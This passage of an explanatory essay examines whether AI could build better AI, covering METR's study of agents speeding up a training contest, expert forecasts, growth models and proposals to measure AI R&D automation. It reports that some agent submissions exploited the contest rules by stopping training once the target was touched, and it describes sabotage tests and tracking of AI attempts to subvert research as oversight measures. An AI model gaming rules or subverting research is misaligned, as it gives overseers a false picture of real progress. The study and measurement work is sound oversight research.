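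METR compares the agents with human researchers using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets but less on larger ones. A model with a horizon of $3,000, for example, is worth using for the first few improvements but becomes more expensive than a person if the work continues.

METR estimated the human labour involved by interviewing two of the most successful contributors and using an AI model to judge how long each record had taken. Both methods suggested that a 1 per cent speed-up takes very roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

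METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, and started them from a March 2026 record. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a real speed-up of about 1.5 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1 per cent. By comparison, METR values all the human work on the contest at about $250,000.

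The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70 per cent of the two best models' ideas. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs". Some of the rejected ideas exploited the rules, such as by stopping training as soon as the model touched the target. The agents typically found a few easy improvements and then almost nothing more, however much they spent. METR compares them to apple pickers who quickly gather the fruit within reach and cannot reach any more by working longer.

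The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of what a 1 per cent speed-up costs people. If it costs $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls from $3,300 to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The agents also spent 70 to 90 per cent of their money on experiments, probably more than they needed to, though METR doubts that a cheaper set-up would have let them find larger improvements. Their progress also levelled off, which matters more because a self-sustaining loop requires AI researchers that keep finding improvements.

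One result from the same study favours acceleration. As people cut the training time from three minutes to one and a half, the work needed for each further 1 per cent reduction stayed about the same. In Jones's equation, this would mean a β close to zero and therefore a very high r. If AI could replace the human contributors, progress on such a problem would speed up quickly. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. Its estimates of working time are also weak, and they leave out much of the outside research that inspired some of the records.

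The models in METR's test are no longer the best. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that the test did not include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Prime Intellect has since tried 18 models on a related contest, which concerns only the rule for adjusting a network's parameters. Its *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that the best run by Fable 5 closed 82 per cent of the gap that the company uses as its yardstick, compared with 54 per cent for Opus 5 and 39 per cent for Opus 4.8. This is a large improvement in a short time, although the contest is different and the ranking does not compare the cost with that of human work. The plateau that METR found may therefore apply to one generation of models rather than to AI agents in general.

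METR's test also leaves out the use of AI as an assistant, which is how most researchers use it. A person who picks the direction and lets agents do the testing could be much faster than either alone, although METR earlier found that people sometimes did worse with AI than without it.

Other researchers have built small systems that repeatedly improve a model or their own methods. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes one, A-Evolve-Training, which tried different ways of training a language model over four rounds and used the results of each round to plan the next. The model's test scores rose modestly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of this kind of research, concludes that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at producing new ones, but that nobody has yet shown reliably accelerating improvement.

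Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI producing better and better AI by itself is "nonsense". He argues that a system would also have to improve its hardware and test itself thoroughly in the real world. His argument is a good reason to doubt that AI could soon do without people altogether, but it is a weaker objection to a software loop, which can run on existing hardware.

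### What researchers and forecasters expect

Researchers who build AI systems disagree about where this work is heading. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest came from elsewhere in industry and from nonprofits. The interviews covered how AI might come to automate AI research, how companies and governments would respond, and what the risks were.

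Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole projects. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought steady improvement would be enough to get there, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data.

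Only two participants clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 expressed some technical doubt about explosive growth. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. These views are compatible, since an unlikely event can still be a serious risk.

Each side had an explanation for the other's opinion. Company researchers said they had seen for themselves how quickly earlier objections became outdated. Sceptics replied that the need to impress investors encourages companies to exaggerate. Company researchers themselves mentioned that firm believers often leave academia to join the leading companies, which could explain part of the divide. Field and colleagues invited 182 people without random selection and found some of them through earlier participants' recommendations, so the sample cannot show how common either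 view is. The interviews also predate the speed-up that METR reports at Anthropic.

METR ran a small forecasting study at about the same time, which Cunningham and colleagues summarise. METR asked participants how likely it was that "effective compute", a measure combining training compute and algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median AI expert put the chance at 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting events) at 8 per cent. The question did not require the acceleration to be self-sustaining, so one caused by a surge in spending on chips would also count.

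Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and co-author of *When AI builds itself*, made a bolder prediction in May 2026. He gave a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Clark knows unpublished details of Anthropic's progress, but his company also benefits if people believe him. His forecast is about automation, which doesn't require progress to accelerate. It would come true even if a model took a year to train a successor only slightly better than itself and AI progress as a whole had slowed down.

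## If superintelligences could not build better ones, would the definition still matter?

An AI that needed a year to train a slightly better successor would not cause anything like the intelligence explosion Good predicted, but it might still be a superintelligence and might transform medicine or decide a war. How much the definition would still matter depends on where the bootstrapping argument fails. People may never build a superintelligence, or they may build one that nobody can improve on. A superintelligence may also excel at everything except AI research, or its successors may improve too slowly to cause an explosion.

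### If nobody builds one

If superintelligence is impossible, or people decide not to build it, the bootstrapping argument does not apply. The feedback loop could still accelerate, because Jones's equation requires only AI systems that can do AI research, run in large numbers and become more efficient quickly enough. Those systems would not need superhuman ability, since being about as good as a competent human researcher would be enough.

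AI research may be one of the first kinds of work that AI automates. Chan and colleagues point out that this research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. A company that automates it gains an advantage over its competitors, and AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's. AI progress could therefore accelerate while AI is still worse than people at running a business or teaching a class.

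If superintelligence were impossible, this acceleration would have to stop short of it, but AI might still improve a lot first. Suppose AI matched the best specialist in every field without surpassing any of them, and cost a thousandth as much to employ. A million such specialists would change the economy enormously, even though Bostrom would not call them a superintelligence, for the same reason he doesn't call a company one.

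If people could build a superintelligence but chose not to, the definition would matter more, because they would have to agree on what they were giving up.

### One superintelligence and no successor

Suppose people build a superintelligence that neither they nor it can ever improve on. Its makers may have used a method that was not extendible, in Chalmers's sense, or the system may already be close to the best its kind of network can do. Good's intelligence explosion would not happen, but the system would still far exceed humans in almost all intellectual work.

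Its influence could also grow while its design stayed the same. According to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the world's supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. After four more years at that rate, owners could run nearly 120 times as many copies of the same system. A system that was at first more capable than any individual but less capable than a large company might overtake the company only because more copies were running.

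A superintelligence that could not build a better one could still upset the balance of power. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work "only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others". They are writing about an intelligence explosion, but their reasoning doesn't require the AI to keep improving. A government with sole access to one superintelligence would keep its advantage until somebody else had a superintelligence too.

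How much the system would speed up technology is less certain. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI that generally surpasses people might not speed it up significantly, because experiments take time, manufacturers need specialised materials, and new products must comply with regulations. These delays could also favour attackers. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. A superintelligence could therefore become dangerous in a field before it brought many benefits.

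Without a successor, some of the risks that worry Ord would disappear. One is that an AI with unintended goals could deliberately corrupt every later system. Another is that large jumps in ability between releases would leave society no chance to learn from moderately powerful systems. If nothing better followed, there would be no line of ever more capable successors to corrupt, and researchers could study the same system for decades. But the jump to that system might itself be large, and its owners might use it before the research was done.

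### Weak only at AI research

Bostrom's definition allows a superintelligence to be weak in a few areas. If AI research were one of these, people would continue to direct that research. The superintelligence could still help indirectly, by designing chips or earning money to buy them.

It might also be weak at only part of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues model this with two algorithms that are both necessary for training, of which AI can improve only one. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two algorithms, their combined efficiency is given by:

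1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose each algorithm uses half the compute at first. If AI makes the one it can improve ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. A hundredfold improvement raises that to 1.98 times, and improving that algorithm alone can never raise it past 2. Progress may speed up at first, but it then stalls unless AI also learns to improve the other algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt".

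Progress stalls in a similar way when an algorithm is close to its limit. If a program uses a chip at 50 per cent of its potential, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new network designs, which take many resources to test.

A superintelligence with this kind of weakness could therefore improve its successors for a while, and outsiders could easily mistake this improvement for self-sustaining acceleration until it stopped.

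### A decade of progress each year

Each superintelligence might also build a better one without the pace increasing further. Ord describes a case in which AI speeds up research by a constant factor of ten. If human researchers alone would have produced the capability curve A(t), the new curve is A(10t). It has the same shape, but a decade of progress now takes a year. If capability used to double every year, it now doubles about every five weeks, and that doubling time stays constant.

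This would be an intelligence explosion in the sense most people now use, since years of progress would happen in months. But it would not be self-sustaining acceleration, because the growth rate would rise once and then stay the same. So the bootstrapping argument's last claim, that the series speeds up, could be false without making the outcome any less dramatic for people living through it.

Ord warns that a constant speed-up of this size would bring many of the dangers of an explosion. For example, a country that took two years to pass an AI law would see 20 years' worth of progress in the meantime. A company three months behind the leader would trail by what used to be two and a half years of progress, so even a small lead could become decisive.

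By contrast, if a superintelligence needed 30 years to build a successor that was 10 per cent better, people would have decades to study each system and adapt to it. Recursive self-improvement would still be happening, but hardly any policy would depend on it. Policymakers would mostly need to know what the existing system could do, just as they would if it had no successor.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

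The feedback loop needs AI that is good at improving AI, and it makes no difference to the loop whether that AI is good at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, C₁, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, C₂, which raise output in the rest of the economy. Better algorithms can raise both, but only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research:

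A → C₁ → faster improvement in A

A → C₂ → economic output

The division is a simplification, as Cunningham and colleagues say. A "narrow" acceleration could include many tasks whose results are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming.

Let E be the percentage by which progress in algorithms speeds up when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. E includes the help from better narrow capabilities, as well as the direct effect of past discoveries on how hard the next ones are to find. The conditions for acceleration are:

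algorithms: E > 1

broad capabilities: E + s > 1

Economists call the extra term, s, a "superelasticity". It measures how the benefit to broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve. If each further 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds less to broad capabilities than the last, s is negative. Progress in algorithms can then accelerate while progress in broad capabilities slows down.

As an invented example, suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes algorithms improve 20 per cent faster. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises broad capabilities by 0.5 per cent at first, but this benefit shrinks by 30 per cent with every doubling. Each doubling therefore multiplies the growth rate of broad capabilities by 1.2 × 0.7, or 0.84. After five doublings, algorithms are improving at about 2.5 times their initial rate, but broad capabilities are improving at less than half of theirs. If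 the pattern continued, broad capabilities would never rise more than about 2.6-fold, however efficient the algorithms became.

If the benefit shrank by only 10 per cent per doubling, the multiplier would be 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08, and both would accelerate. Nobody has measured whether the benefit shrinks, or how fast.

Cunningham and colleagues think it could plausibly shrink, because a lack of data could hold AI back more in practical work than in optimisation, where computers already outperform people at many well-defined problems. AI could then solve famous mathematical problems and help discover new materials but progress slowly in messier fields. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

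Narrow progress could still turn into broad progress. An AI that was only trying to improve its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning while people use it. Such a model could learn how a particular hospital or factory works from limited experience, so a shortage of training data would matter much less. This may not happen, but the possibility means slow progress in the wider economy would not prove that narrow acceleration was harmless.

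It also means that AI research could accelerate for years before any system met a general definition of superintelligence. A government that waited for such a system might not act until most of the acceleration had already happened.

### Three definitions compared

People disagree about self-improvement partly because they use "superintelligence" for systems with quite different abilities. The table compares three possible definitions.

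| Definition | What it implies about self-improvement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Better than any individual at every intellectual task | A copy could replace any one AI researcher | Whether many copies could match a whole AI company |
| Better than organised humanity at every intellectual task | With the same resources, it could do whatever human AI developers can reliably do | Whether a better system is possible, and how long it would take to build |
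| Able to build its successor unaided | It needs no human labour for the next system | Whether the successor is better, and whether either system is good at anything besides AI research |

Outdoing organised humanity is the hardest of these abilities to test, because researchers can compare an AI with individual specialists but can't arrange a contest against the whole of humanity.

Building a successor unaided is easier to observe, because a company could keep its staff out of the process and see what the AI produced. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic similarly define recursive self-improvement in terms of full automation. An AI that can build its successor unaided could still be useless outside AI research, so calling it a superintelligence would be misleading.

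None of these definitions guarantees that a superintelligence could build a better successor. If they required that ability, the bootstrapping argument would be true by definition, but nobody would know whether such a system could exist. The requirement would also exclude an AI that outdid all of humanity but had reached the limit of what is possible, which would be absurd. It is better to define superintelligence by what a system can do and treat whether it can build a better one as a separate question.

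### What campaigners and governments mean by it

In October 2025, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and others called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised their Statement on Superintelligence, published the full wording in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

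The statement is one sentence long and doesn't define superintelligence. Its introduction, which appears in the online post *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, refers to systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Some news coverage used looser definitions, such as AI that is "vastly more capable than humans" in Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

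The introduction doesn't mention self-improvement, so the case for a ban doesn't depend on the bootstrapping argument. A single superintelligence that never improved could still cause the harms the signatories fear, including mass unemployment and loss of human control. The introduction leaves open whether "all humans" means each person or everyone working together, and "essentially all" allows exceptions. The wording also does not clearly cover a system that outperforms people only at AI research, even though such a system might soon produce a superintelligence.

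The United States government now uses the term very differently. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord is a voluntary framework, not a new law. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the process.

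The term is in the accord's title, but the commitments concern "frontier models", meaning the most advanced AI systems, and would be the same if nobody ever built a superintelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the one-page text, and the quoted passages define neither term. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the document is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which describes it better.

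On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the order covers correspondence, communications and "non-statutory documents", so it doesn't change the wording of existing laws. Business Standard reports that the order also gave officials 60 days, until late November, to propose a federal definition.

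The official term replaces "artificial intelligence", so it covers ordinary AI as well as the most advanced systems. Anyone who read the 2025 statement in that sense would take it as a call to ban all AI development. The claim that superintelligences can build superintelligences would also lose its original meaning, because it would cover any AI system that helped to make another.

AI companies can set thresholds for AI research without using the word "superintelligence". Anthropic's threshold, for example, is two years of progress in one year. An AI that was worse than people at most jobs could cross it, while a superintelligence that nobody used for AI research would not.

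### Regulating automation or capability

Governments that want to regulate the feedback loop could therefore measure the automation of AI research directly. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for this in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They recommend that companies and independent organisations start tracking the metrics, and that governments support the work and set up confidential reporting.

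Some of the metrics come from experiments. Researchers could give the same tasks to people alone, AI systems alone, and mixed teams. If the AI systems alone did best, companies would have more reason to automate the work. If the mixed teams did best, people would still be contributing. In another experiment, researchers would instruct an AI to sabotage a simulated project and count how often the company's safeguards detected the sabotage.

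Other metrics come from company records and staff surveys. They include how researchers spend their time, which actions AI can take without human approval, how often AI systems try to subvert real research, and how much AI contributes to major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run.

Many of these figures help to estimate what *Measuring AI R&D Automation* calls the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap if AI produces more code and experiments than people can review, or if researchers lose the detailed knowledge they need to find mistakes. It could also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave extensive records of their work and can help people check it. The metrics are often more informative together than individually. For example, it would be worrying if AI made more of the major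 decisions while defects in its work increased.

Regulators could start using these metrics without agreeing on what intelligence is or waiting for AI to surpass people at everything. The figures could help them decide what companies must report, or whether to require a minimum level of human involvement. Not having to wait is a strong argument for measuring automation, because the loop could speed up even if AI is only good at research.

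However, each metric can be misleading. One is the share of research spending that goes to compute, which tends to rise as AI replaces staff. If a company spends $3 billion on compute and $1 billion on staff, that share is 75 per cent. Tripling the compute spending raises it to 90 per cent, even if the company's AI does no more of the research than before.

Regulators would also have to decide how much automation is too much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no agreed answer. Neither Anthropic nor the other company it discusses has proposed a level of automation that would trigger limits. Anthropic's two-years-in-one threshold applies to the resulting pace of progress, not to the share of the work that AI does. Counting defects doesn't provide a clear limit either, and reveals a problem only after mistakes have happened.

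Measuring automation could also miss a superintelligence that its owner used only for espionage, propaganda or weapons design. Records of how the owner did its AI research might hardly change, even though the system was extremely dangerous. This is the best argument for keeping a definition based on overall capability, which would cover a superintelligence that never improved or one that was weak only at AI research.

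Overall capability is hard to use as a legal threshold, though. Nobody can test "essentially all cognitive tasks", and a developer could point to a few weak areas to argue that its system didn't qualify. By the time the system was indisputably a superintelligence, it might be too late for the rule to help.

Chan and colleagues suggest stricter reporting and auditing for companies whose systems lead the field in AI research ability or exceed some threshold for it. Regulators could test this ability more easily than superintelligence, and could do so before a company used the system, but they would still need separate thresholds for other dangerous abilities. The White House accord already lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas for companies to monitor, and tests in those areas would not depend on a definition of superintelligence.

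Regulators could therefore do most of this work without defining superintelligence, but people who want to ban superintelligence itself would need a definition, because developers would have to know which systems they were forbidden to build.
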